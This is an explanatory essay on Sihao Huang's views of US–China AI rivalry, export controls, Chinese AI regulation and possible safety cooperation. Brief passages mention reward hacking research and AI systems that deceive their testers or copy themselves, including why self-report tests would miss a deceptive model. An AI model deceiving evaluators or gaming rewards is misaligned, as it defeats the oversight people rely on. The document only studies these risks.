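# Sihao Huang's views on US–China cooperation on AI safety and China's safety community

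## Who is Sihao Huang, and why negotiate with a rival?

Sihao Huang is a researcher on Chinese AI and semiconductor policy. In 2023 and 2024, Huang argued publicly that the United States should keep its lead over China in artificial intelligence while negotiating with China about the technology's dangers. These two aims seem to conflict, but they may be compatible.

Huang comes from Guangzhou in southern China, grew up in Singapore and later moved to New York. According to the Marshall Scholarship's profile, *Sihao Huang*, Huang studied physics and electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded a company that built satellite electronics and space propulsion systems, and started an undergraduate politics journal. Huang spent the 2022–2023 academic year in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar, researching industrial policy while ChatGPT came out and Chinese officials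 scrambled to respond. Huang then went to Oxford for a doctorate in politics and also held a fellowship at RAND, the American policy research institute. A speaker's note from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations also lists Huang as an external adviser to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The public record is short:

- 11 October 2023: *China goes on the offensive in the chip war* (2023), by Huang and Bill Drexel, in the magazine Foreign Affairs. Drexel was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.
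- Autumn 2023: Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk.
- 3 November 2023: comments on Chinese surveillance research in TIME, in Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023).
- July 2024: a long interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, under the title *Sihao Huang on the risk that US–China AI competition leads to war* (2024). It is the fullest statement of Huang's views.
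- Undated: a talk at Oxford on China's "State of AI".

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *Sihao Huang*, also mentions Politico. A limited search found no Politico piece, no statement dated after July 2024, and no new job since then.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Diplomats classify talks by who attends. Track one talks are between governments, track 1.5 talks mix officials with outsiders, and track two talks are for people outside government, such as academics and retired officials.

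### Three ways out of a race

Huang told 80,000 Hours that the US and China were in an AI race, but a lopsided one. He said engineers in Shenzhen were anxious to catch up with the United States, and the Chinese government wanted to win. But an average engineer at Google DeepMind probably did not wake up thinking about Baidu's test scores, because the competitors that mattered were nearby, at Anthropic and OpenAI.

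Huang feared recklessness. An autonomous weapon might sometimes kill its own users but react in a tenth of a second, where a human needs minutes. If China deployed it, American commanders might feel they had to deploy one too, although neither country wants such a weapon on a battlefield.

Huang saw three ways to avoid this. One is to be so far ahead that no race exists. Huang credited export controls with creating such a lead, which let the United States slow down and regulate its own AI without worrying about being overtaken. The controls were meant to be selective. Huang wanted China to be able to run TikTok and shopping recommendations, but not to have the capabilities that threaten security or human rights. Huang conceded that the line between the two is hard to draw and moves as the technology changes.

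Coordination is meant for when the gap between the two countries closes. The two governments could link AI to other issues they negotiate, so that each gets something in return for its concessions. They could also develop ways to verify a deal, such as technical checks on whether the other side is training a model above an agreed threshold or whether a model has particular capabilities.

Huang also thought people underrate the value of reassuring a rival that coming second would not be ruinous. If Chinese leaders believed that an American breakthrough would benefit them too, they would have less reason to direct their whole economy towards getting there first. Huang suggested credible commitments to share the windfall. Asked for a signal that Washington could send soon, Huang said it could treat poorer countries' access to AI, and help in using it, as seriously as it treats the spread of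 dangerous systems.

### The dilemma in numbers

Huang described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to defect whatever the other does. He gave no figures, so the payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
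| US rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China is careful, the US scores 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If China rushes, the US scores 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful, so the US does better by rushing either way. The same is true for China, so both countries rush and score 2, when they could have scored 3 if both had been careful.

Now tie AI to something else that both governments value, say a trade agreement, so that a country that rushes loses 2 there.

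| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| US rushes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If its rival is careful, a government now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by rushing. If its rival rushes, it gets 1 by being careful and 0 by rushing. Being careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither government has to trust the other's good intentions.

Each country has to be able to catch the other rushing. A country that rushes undetected keeps its trade agreement, so the deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In this example, rushing gains a country 1 over being careful, whatever its rival does, so a penalty of 2 works only if the chance of detection is better than one in two. If the chance is one in four, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, rushing against a careful rival yields 3.5, and the dilemma returns. At those odds, the penalty would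 have to exceed 4 to deter rushing.

This is why verification matters so much to Huang's scheme, but it is also the scheme's least supported part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor AI chips, notes that the export controls themselves depend on somebody being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot shipments diverted through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud. The controls alone provide none of those abilities.

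Like a penalty, reassurance can remove the incentive to rush. If a lone rusher in the first table gives 1.5 of its 4 to the country that held back, both end up with 2.5. A country then gets less from rushing alone than from mutual care, and more from holding back against a rusher than from rushing too. But a promise to make this transfer is hard to believe, because it falls due when the winner has least need to honour it.

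A big lead does less than either, because it removes the American fear of being overtaken but not the temptation to rush, which still scores 4 against 3. Huang said the lead gave the United States room to be careful, but it doesn't make American companies be careful. If Huang was right about whom DeepMind's engineers were watching, those companies were racing one another anyway.

The size of the prize matters too. If leaders come to think that the winner will dominate permanently, the payoff of 4 is effectively 20, and no trade agreement is worth enough to restrain them.

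### Why a country that trails still counts

Huang gave several reasons to negotiate with a country well behind the AI frontier, despite the objection that such a country can't cause a frontier catastrophe.

The simplest reason to negotiate is that China could get frontier models without building them. In 2024 Meta looked likely to release versions of its Llama model at or above the level of GPT-4, then the usual benchmark. Anyone in China could download such a model, run it on local hardware and remove its safeguards. China could also steal models. Huang counted three or four American companies at the frontier and doubted that all of them could withstand hackers working for a state.

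Dangerous systems also don't have to be large. Biological design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, take far less computing power than the biggest language models. Huang thought a system built for cyberattacks might not need a language model's general reasoning either. China already had the chips to train such systems. China could misuse them deliberately, or a Chinese developer could publish one and let it spread.

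Huang spent the most time on the risk of what some researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so improves itself very quickly. He imagined a country in 2040 with a system roughly as capable as humans in almost every domain, and enough computing power to run it on a vast scale. If that country is China, Americans would want it to talk to the rest of the world before going ahead. If it is the United States, a Chinese leader might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike, believing that America is about to become dominant forever. Huang wanted an agreement that gives several countries, including poorer ones such as Mozambique, shared control over whether to go ahead. On this argument, China matters because of what it could do to stop another country, and its rank in AI is almost irrelevant.

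The 2040 story is a stronger argument than the point about Llama, which events have partly reversed. Huang imagined China picking up American models that anyone could download, but by December 2026 the best such model was Chinese.

### The American lead, then and now

In July 2024, Huang estimated that China's language models were one and a half to two years behind American ones. Huang measured the gap from when GPT-4 was trained, in mid or late 2022, to when companies such as Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek came close to matching it. Huang did not think they were catching up very fast and called it an open question whether they could reach the next generation of models. American firms were discussing computing clusters that would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. China could not buy the newest chips, and its factories made ten to a hundred times fewer advanced wafers, the silicon discs that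 chips are made from, than the rest of the world.

That estimate is long out of date. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Huang counted from when GPT-4 was in training, whereas Raschka compared finished models that people can use, which leaves out whatever the laboratories keep to themselves. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, Huang's lag in July 2024 comes to about sixteen months, still some five times Raschka's figure. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", gave the United States a longer lead than Raschka did, at six to nine months, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House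 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks had earlier said that people thought Chinese models were years behind until DeepSeek showed that the gap was months.

The US no longer has a comfortable lead, at least among models the public can use. It is harder to say whether export controls failed, because China kept getting capable chips and then the policy changed direction. Huang explained to 80,000 Hours how China got them. In October 2022 Washington barred sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips. The slower connections were supposed to make large training clusters inefficient, but Chinese engineers built efficient clusters anyway and trained models near GPT-4's level on them. A year later new rules restricted chips by total performance and by performance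 per unit of area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which was weaker at calculation than the H100 but had more memory bandwidth, making it good for running trained models. Smugglers also brought in perhaps tens of thousands of banned chips, worth close to a billion dollars, though Huang stressed how uncertain that number was.

Later the US government itself loosened the rules and let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that this eases Chinese firms' shortage of computing power in the short term but does not change China's push to build its own chips. By November 2026 US policy had changed direction again, with a Commerce Department rule, listed by the Center for a New American Security, on Chinese companies' remote use of restricted chips.

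Supporters of the controls can point to hardware. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and were falling further behind, in significant part because of the controls. That is compatible with Raschka's three months, because a company short of chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) lists that pressure, along with the drive for a self-reliant chip supply, among the incentives Chinese policymakers face. In 2024, Huang warned that Chinese labs without enough computing power would explore other routes to advanced AI, but he called a path to overtaking the United States "a narrow one". The chip lead may yet turn into a wider lead in models, but so far it has given the United States much less time than Huang's argument needs.

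Huang never called export controls a complete solution, and few people now do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) judged that the controls had worked reasonably well but had pushed China to invest more in its own chips and would not ultimately keep it from getting frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also concluded that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from further developing advanced AI.

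### Do the controls spoil the talks?

Huang argued that a country can impose restrictions on a rival while negotiating with it, provided the restrictions are narrow and the talks stick to shared dangers. The ChinaTalk column called for cooperation issue by issue, on matters such as the risks from frontier models, without compromise on ethical questions. In Foreign Affairs (2023), Huang and Drexel preferred excessive restrictions to insufficient ones, but only in targeted areas. They also proposed softening the policy later by building mechanisms into chips that block prohibited uses. American firms could then sell advanced chips to China for legitimate uses, and China would have less reason to make its own.

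Drexel did not share Huang's hopes for the talks. Three weeks after their article appeared, Drexel told Henshall that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China", above all in AI, and that cooperation was unlikely. Drexel added that American diplomats complain that whenever they try to treat a shared concern separately, China puts the wider contest with the United States first.

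This is a serious problem for Huang, especially when it comes to reassuring China. Washington can't easily tell Beijing that it will share the benefits of AI while refusing to sell it the chips, and Chinese diplomats regularly complain about access to technology. American officials have made reassurance harder. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* notes that in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Huang's distinction between blocking dangerous uses and holding a country back is real, but a Chinese official who heard Sullivan would have little reason to believe in it.

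Linking issues can also backfire. China answered the controls with licensing rules for rare earths and other critical minerals, turning them into what the Asia Society calls a "two-way leverage contest". Each side can now penalize the other, as in the second table, but both are using their penalties to fight over chips and minerals, and neither has attached one to careless AI development.

Others object that the controls cause ill will without any benefit. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (the Huang of the title is Jensen Huang of Nvidia), argues that they only advance China's push for self-sufficiency. But MacCarthy also says that Chinese authorities don't want American chips in their systems anyway, because dependence gives Washington leverage over them. If so, dropping the controls would not stop the push, and Tang and Tran's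 finding that H200 sales have not altered it supports this. The argument from self-sufficiency is therefore weaker than Drexel's.

One counterargument to Drexel comes from Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without mending their relations, as Washington and Moscow did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Drexel also allowed that effective controls might help, because Chinese leaders who thought they could not keep pace might press for strict international safety rules to slow the Americans; that incentive weakens as China catches up.

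Events in 2026 support Trager on the narrow point that the two can coexist. At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), with chip controls still in force. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that export controls were not part of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. In mid-November MacCarthy still expected the safety dialogue to go ahead the following week, before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

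But Huang's bargain depends on linking the subjects, and Bessent kept them separate. Leaving chips out of the talks probably made the proposal easier to put to Beijing, but it also meant that Bessent could not offer access to chips, which China has repeatedly asked for, in return for inspections or limits on training.

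## Did Huang think China's rules and researchers were serious about safety?

Inspections and limits on training are worth negotiating only if Beijing and Washington worry about some of the same dangers. In his July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Huang said that China regulated AI more than the United States did, but mainly to control what its citizens can read, say and generate. He didn't think these rules did much about catastrophic risks yet, but he thought they could.

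The Communist Party's worry about algorithms is older than chatbots. Huang traced it to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao picked different articles for each reader, so officials who were used to writing the headlines of the People's Daily could no longer decide what everybody saw. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a similar history in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He found that the term "algorithmic recommendation" first appeared in Chinese state media in 2017, during a Party backlash against ByteDance's apps.

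### Three rules from the internet censor

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, led the three rules that Huang considered the most enforceable.

The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), companies must spread "positive energy" and promote approved content on front pages and in lists of popular searches. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, protect pay and rest time for workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, and stop charging customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Huang thought the Party had ignored delivery workers until their anger boiled over and tech companies' power began to look like a threat to the state.

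Huang was mistaken in saying that the security report this rule introduced was voluntary at first. Any service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people has to file a self-assessment within ten working days of starting up, and a company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,000). The mistake matters a little because this filing system is one of the tools Huang hoped China would reuse for safety.

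The CAC's second rule covers deepfakes, which Chinese regulators call "deep synthesis", and took effect in January 2023. Huang gave the example of a user who asks for a picture of Xi Jinping on a unicycle in front of Tiananmen Square, and said the request would go into a database, tied to the user's national ID number. AGORA's translation of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) largely supports this, although users can also prove their identity with a mobile phone number. Companies must review what users type in, keep logs and report illegal content. They must also label realistic fakes, prompt users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice, and assess the security of tools for such editing. Huang thought the protections for faces and voices were perhaps good regulation, but found other parts of the rule terrifying.

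The third rule, on generative AI, came out as a draft on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT. The draft, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires output to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and requires companies to ensure that training data is true, accurate, objective and diverse. No company that trains a model on a large part of the internet can promise that. Huang pointed out that regulators can't check it either, so companies tend to get into trouble after a public incident. How strictly the CAC applies such a rule then depends on the political mood, and there is room for corruption.

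### What Beijing gave up, and what it never covered

Huang said the draft would have made companies retrain a model within 30 days of finding harmful output, instead of just filtering it. The draft gave them three months, but Huang was right that regulators then backed down. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released in July 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The CAC had also retreated on its earlier recommendation rule, deleting a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" between the draft and final versions.

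Huang thought regulators retreated in 2023 because the economy was weak after the pandemic and China had seen how far ahead the Americans were. Singer and Sheehan likewise find that since 2017, Chinese leaders have loosened control of AI when they felt behind and tightened it when they felt strong, so the retreat may not be permanent. But it does show which provisions Beijing would trade for growth. Huang noted that regulators stayed "razor-focused" on information control while easing off on other social harms and on safety.

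The more serious problem for anyone worried about catastrophe is that the rules apply only to services offered to the public. A company can train a model and use it internally without being subject to them. Huang thought this was intentional, because Beijing wanted to interfere as little as possible with companies trying to catch up. DigiChina's translation of the 2023 draft includes "research, development, and use" in the rules' scope, though the Chinese sentence can also mean only products offered to the public. The final version leaves out research and development.

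The 2040 scenario Huang fears falls into this gap. The country in it could use its system for AI research without ever launching a chatbot, and a regulator that waits for a product launch would find out too late.

### Why Huang was hopeful anyway

Huang was hopeful partly because the CAC already had a registry of algorithms, a system of security assessments, and staff with experience of questioning AI companies. Sheehan calls the registry reusable "scaffolding" and notes that all three rules rely on it. Companies already report on a form which data they used, and the CAC could add a question about whether the model helps people make pathogens. This would be a small change to the paperwork, but it would not cover models still in the laboratory unless companies also had to file before training.

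Huang also thought that safety served the Party's interests. Disasters such as Chernobyl and COVID threaten authoritarian governments. In China, COVID led to some of the biggest protests since Tiananmen Square. The government wants to trace every post to a named person, so it would not want anonymous AI agents on its internet. It also would not want terrorists using AI to make bioweapons.

There were signs that TC260, a Chinese standards body, took safety seriously. In a standard that Huang quoted, TC260 tells AI companies to "pay special attention" to whether their systems can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves, and to what the systems can do in cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. American safety researchers worry about much the same risks. The standard was not directly enforceable, but Huang thought that making it so was "very much within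 reach". TC260 is a good place for such language because, as Singer and Sheehan explain, it is associated with the CAC and writes the technical documents that show companies how to comply with the generative AI rule. However, the standard does not forbid companies to release a model that can copy itself.

The Chinese word ānquán (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Officials had long used it for political security, and Huang said that AI safety researchers had borrowed it for their own concerns. Scientists worried about losing control of AI can therefore describe the risk with a word that officials already take seriously.

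However, outsiders often can't tell which meaning of ānquán a speaker intends. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI ānquán. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, inferred the meaning from where the sentence appears. It follows food and drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public safety and disaster relief, while the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, but could not say which ones.

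### The AI law that Huang expected

In 2024, two teams of Chinese scholars were circulating drafts of a national AI law. One team was at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Huang believed a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law led the other. Many of the people involved read the White House's executive order on AI and met American and British researchers, some in track two dialogues. Huang called Chinese regulation "highly permeable". The government had little expertise on the details, so an idea from abroad could enter the law if a respected Chinese scholar proposed it.

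Huang expected the law to pass at some point, unless Beijing got "cold feet" about hindering AI development. Beijing does seem to have hesitated. Singer and Sheehan reported that by July 2025 China had delayed the law and was making incremental changes to its existing rules instead. The main new rule of that year requires companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025, both visibly and in a file's metadata. According to the translation in Sidley's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it applies to companies already covered by the three CAC rules. Labels help against fakes but don't address the risk of a model deceiving its testers.

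One of Huang's reasons for optimism has also reversed. Huang thought China would give up little by passing a safety law because it was not at the frontier. Chinese models are now only months behind American ones, so strict rules on advanced models would hurt Chinese companies much more than they would have in 2024.

### Rival ministries and the smog over Beijing

Huang thought the biggest Western misunderstanding was to treat the Chinese government as a single actor. At least four bodies had a claim to AI policy:

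- The CAC had the strongest legal tools and cared most about content.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology had published ethics principles and was relatively pro-safety. It sent its vice minister to the Bletchley summit, the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promoted the spread of new technology through industry. It also hosted CAICT, a think tank that writes AI tests.
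- The National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planner, had recently received a mandate to develop AI.

People in Beijing kept telling Huang that their own organisation was in charge. He took this to mean that the leadership hadn't decided, and that outsiders still had a chance to influence the decision.

Huang hoped that honest communication about AI's dangers could change Beijing's mind, as had happened with climate change, an analogy he borrowed from Sheehan. In the 1980s and 1990s the People's Daily treated climate change as an excuse for rich countries to stop poor ones from industrialising. Beijing's view changed over the following two decades, as thick smog covered the capital, officials realised that green technology could be good for Chinese industry, and Xi probably became convinced that the problem was real.

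The analogy gives reason to hope that Beijing can change its mind, but less reason to hope that foreigners can persuade it to. Smog was a local harm that every official could see, and green technology made money. AI has not yet caused a harm as local and visible to Chinese leaders, and safety testing earns much less than selling solar panels.

The rivalry between the ministries also developed in a way a safety advocate wouldn't want. The planning commission signed the final generative AI rule second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures is one measure of influence in China. Singer and Sheehan describe the commission as a rising coordinator of AI policy that challenged the CAC's dominance. So policy was open to influence, as Huang said, but an agency whose main job is economic growth took advantage of that. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan still listed the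 lead agency for the new period as "TBD".

### What the researchers were working on

Most Chinese safety research in 2024 was about alignment, or training a model to behave as its developers want. Huang said developers mostly wanted to keep their models from saying anything the Party dislikes. He said companies had gone out of business because a product contradicted the Party or joked about Xi, so other companies had strong reason to take this work seriously. The state's main science foundation also funded alignment research.

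Huang singled out Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-affiliated institute, for its papers on how someone could combine open models to produce harmful content or turn an aligned model into a harmful one, and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. Tsinghua University's language model laboratory was also starting alignment work. Huang thought Chinese researchers were at the frontier on several of these questions but framed them as present-day problems. Chinese work on catastrophic risks was less mature.

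CAICT's safety benchmark shows how immature Chinese safety testing could be. Its evaluation of "AI consciousness" covered whether a model appeals for rights and whether it has "anti-humanity inclinations". According to Huang, the testers checked for both by asking the model. A deceptive model would give the reassuring answer, and a harmless one might fail because it was trained on a lot of science fiction. To find out whether a model can deceive people or copy itself, testers have to give it a chance to do so and watch what it does.

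China's senior scientists were ahead of its testers in taking AI safety seriously. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Another co-author, Lan Xue, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. The paper warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and called on big companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Sheehan argues that such scientists matter more in China than in America, because Chinese officials consult academics, while American debates follow technology executives. But in August 2024 he found that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety work, unlike their American counterparts.

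Two years later, experts who attended the same conference in Shanghai had different impressions. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and give little priority to loss of control, and that regulators still care most about content. Paul Triolo, a co-author, writes that China's safety community "has come a long way". Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs OpenCompass, a testing platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and its director presented a system for testing AI agents and their use of tools throughout development. In Beijing, a group led by the scientist Yi Zeng has built a benchmark that includes catastrophic and existential risks.

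These accounts are compatible, because Graylin described companies and regulators while Triolo described research institutes. China has become much better at testing frontier models since Huang spoke, but the testers have little power over the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

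Some of the Chinese developers Graylin met blamed Washington for part of the problem, saying that companies short of chips test less thoroughly. This is plausible, but the same companies want more chips, and nothing obliges them to spend extra computing power on safety.

### Talk and costly signals

Huang argued that China's leaders took extreme risks seriously, citing a speech that he said China gave to the UN Security Council in July 2023. The speech included the line "we have not yet given superintelligence any reasons to protect human beings".

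The speaker, Yi Zeng, whose group later built the benchmark on catastrophic risks, was not representing China. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), lists him as an invited briefer alongside Jack Clark of the American company Anthropic. The remark about superintelligence appears in the text published as the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), shortly after a sentence about AI exploiting human weakness that the United Nations' meeting summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes to Zeng. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately. A Reuters report, South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*, takes its headline from China's contribution, which expressed real concern but in much vaguer terms. Huang's example shows what a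 leading Chinese scientist believed rather than what the government did.

Huang gave more weight to costly signals, acts that show sincerity because they require giving something up, than to speeches. He said that most Americans tell pollsters they worry about AI, but that this reveals little until they have to accept slower growth or fewer tools. When asked whether Chinese officials had sent any costly signals, he said, "I don't think so." He added that there had been few anywhere, including at the top AI laboratories. Spending on safety research came closest, but it also helps companies sell their products. Huang wasn't sure that demanding such signals was the priority in 2024, when governments still had to understand the risks and build the means to deal with them.

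China has sent many signals that required less of it. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks, which, as Sheehan notes, placed no new requirements on anyone. Around the time DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. Xi told a Politburo study session that AI could bring unprecedented risks. After Xi's speech at the 2026 conference in Shanghai, a leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". These signals make it easier for Chinese scientists to work on safety and for foreigners to raise it, but they don't oblige any Chinese company to hold back a dangerous model.

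Beijing does make companies apply the kind of control it cares about. They must screen their chatbots for political content, and CAC teams audit the answers. On safety in the wider sense, Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis while regulators were loosening the generative AI rule. The saying's word for security, ānquán, also means safety. This ambiguity helps safety researchers get a hearing, but it also helps people who want faster development.

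## Which kinds of cooperation did Huang think feasible?

Huang looked for common ground in what Beijing was asking for. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of mostly developing countries. The initiative set out how China thinks the world should manage AI. In the ChinaTalk column and later interview, Huang identified three Chinese aims in it: access to technology, sovereignty over regulation, and security.

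The demand for access was largely a complaint about American chip policy. The initiative calls for "equal rights to develop and use AI" for large and small countries alike, whatever their political system, and criticises "technological monopolies". Huang thought China was also trying to win over developing countries, which have good reasons to want AI. The United States could not meet China's own demand without dropping the export controls.

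Sovereignty means that each country regulates AI in its own way, which Huang paraphrased for 80,000 Hours as "Leave us alone". The initiative also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or intervene in a country's internal affairs. In a country that censors foreign news, this objection could apply to a chatbot that answers truthfully about Tiananmen Square. A democracy can't agree to much of this without accepting other countries' censorship as legitimate.

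Huang saw the most room for agreement on security. The initiative proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", similar to what American, British and European officials had proposed. It also says that AI should always remain "under human control" and that countries should work together to stop terrorists from misusing AI. China could agree to these measures without tolerating dissent, and the United States could do so without selling chips. Both governments would also be worse off if a terrorist group got help from AI in making a pathogen.

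Wording that both governments can accept is weak evidence that they can cooperate. ChinaTalk's editor responded to the plan for tiers of risk with "whatever that means!", and Huang noted that in 2021 China had signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have banned its own practices. A shared interest is better evidence, and on this point later reporting best supports the passage about terrorists. After the Shanghai conference of July 2026, Graylin and colleagues reported that proposals about bad actors in the cyber, biological and chemical domains had better prospects in China than proposals about AI escaping human control. That may be changing. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

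### A Chinese safety authority

In the 2024 interview, Huang's near-term goal was for China to set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan, which test advanced models and coordinate safety work nationally. Huang imagined the Chinese body inside the industry or science ministry, coordinating safety rules and serving as the contact point for summits and the United Nations. To create it, Beijing would have had to choose one ministry over its rivals.

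After Bletchley, several Chinese groups seemed to be bidding to become the national AI safety institute, and websites appeared that purported to represent it, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Beijing avoided choosing between them. In February 2025, a coalition of existing institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Another member, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, has little connection to AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to balance the members focused on safety.

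CnAISDA has eminent people, including Andrew Yao, Lan Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. But when Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, they found no dedicated staff or budget, and a website only in English. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself did not. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published that October, called it more of an engagement platform than a supervision system. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

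So CnAISDA is something like the contact point Huang wanted, but without the authority. The other countries at first left China out of their network of safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as China's bid for a seat at the table. By July 2026, the association was "Representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

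Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing usually governs strategic technologies through overlapping bodies. He is probably right about China, but without a single institute, foreigners lose much of the benefit Huang had in mind, which was knowing whom to call. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Nearly two months later, they still had not said publicly who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

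### Trading company promises

Huang also wanted China to sign an expanded version of the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from American AI companies in 2023. Companies would deliberately try to make their models behave harmfully, a practice called red-teaming, and would let outsiders do it too. They would report the hazards they found to governments and spend more on safety research. Each country would also develop independent evaluators.

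Huang also wanted Chinese companies to adopt scaling policies, which set out in advance when a model is too dangerous to keep deploying until protections improve. This is a much bigger commitment than red-teaming, because the company has already said which results would make it stop. With red-teaming alone, a company could discover that its model helps people make nerve agents and release it anyway.

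China was unlikely to sign a document just because the White House had written it. Huang therefore proposed a diplomatic exchange of "we do more safety, you do more safety", in which the Americans would also adopt whatever was useful in Chinese companies' promises.

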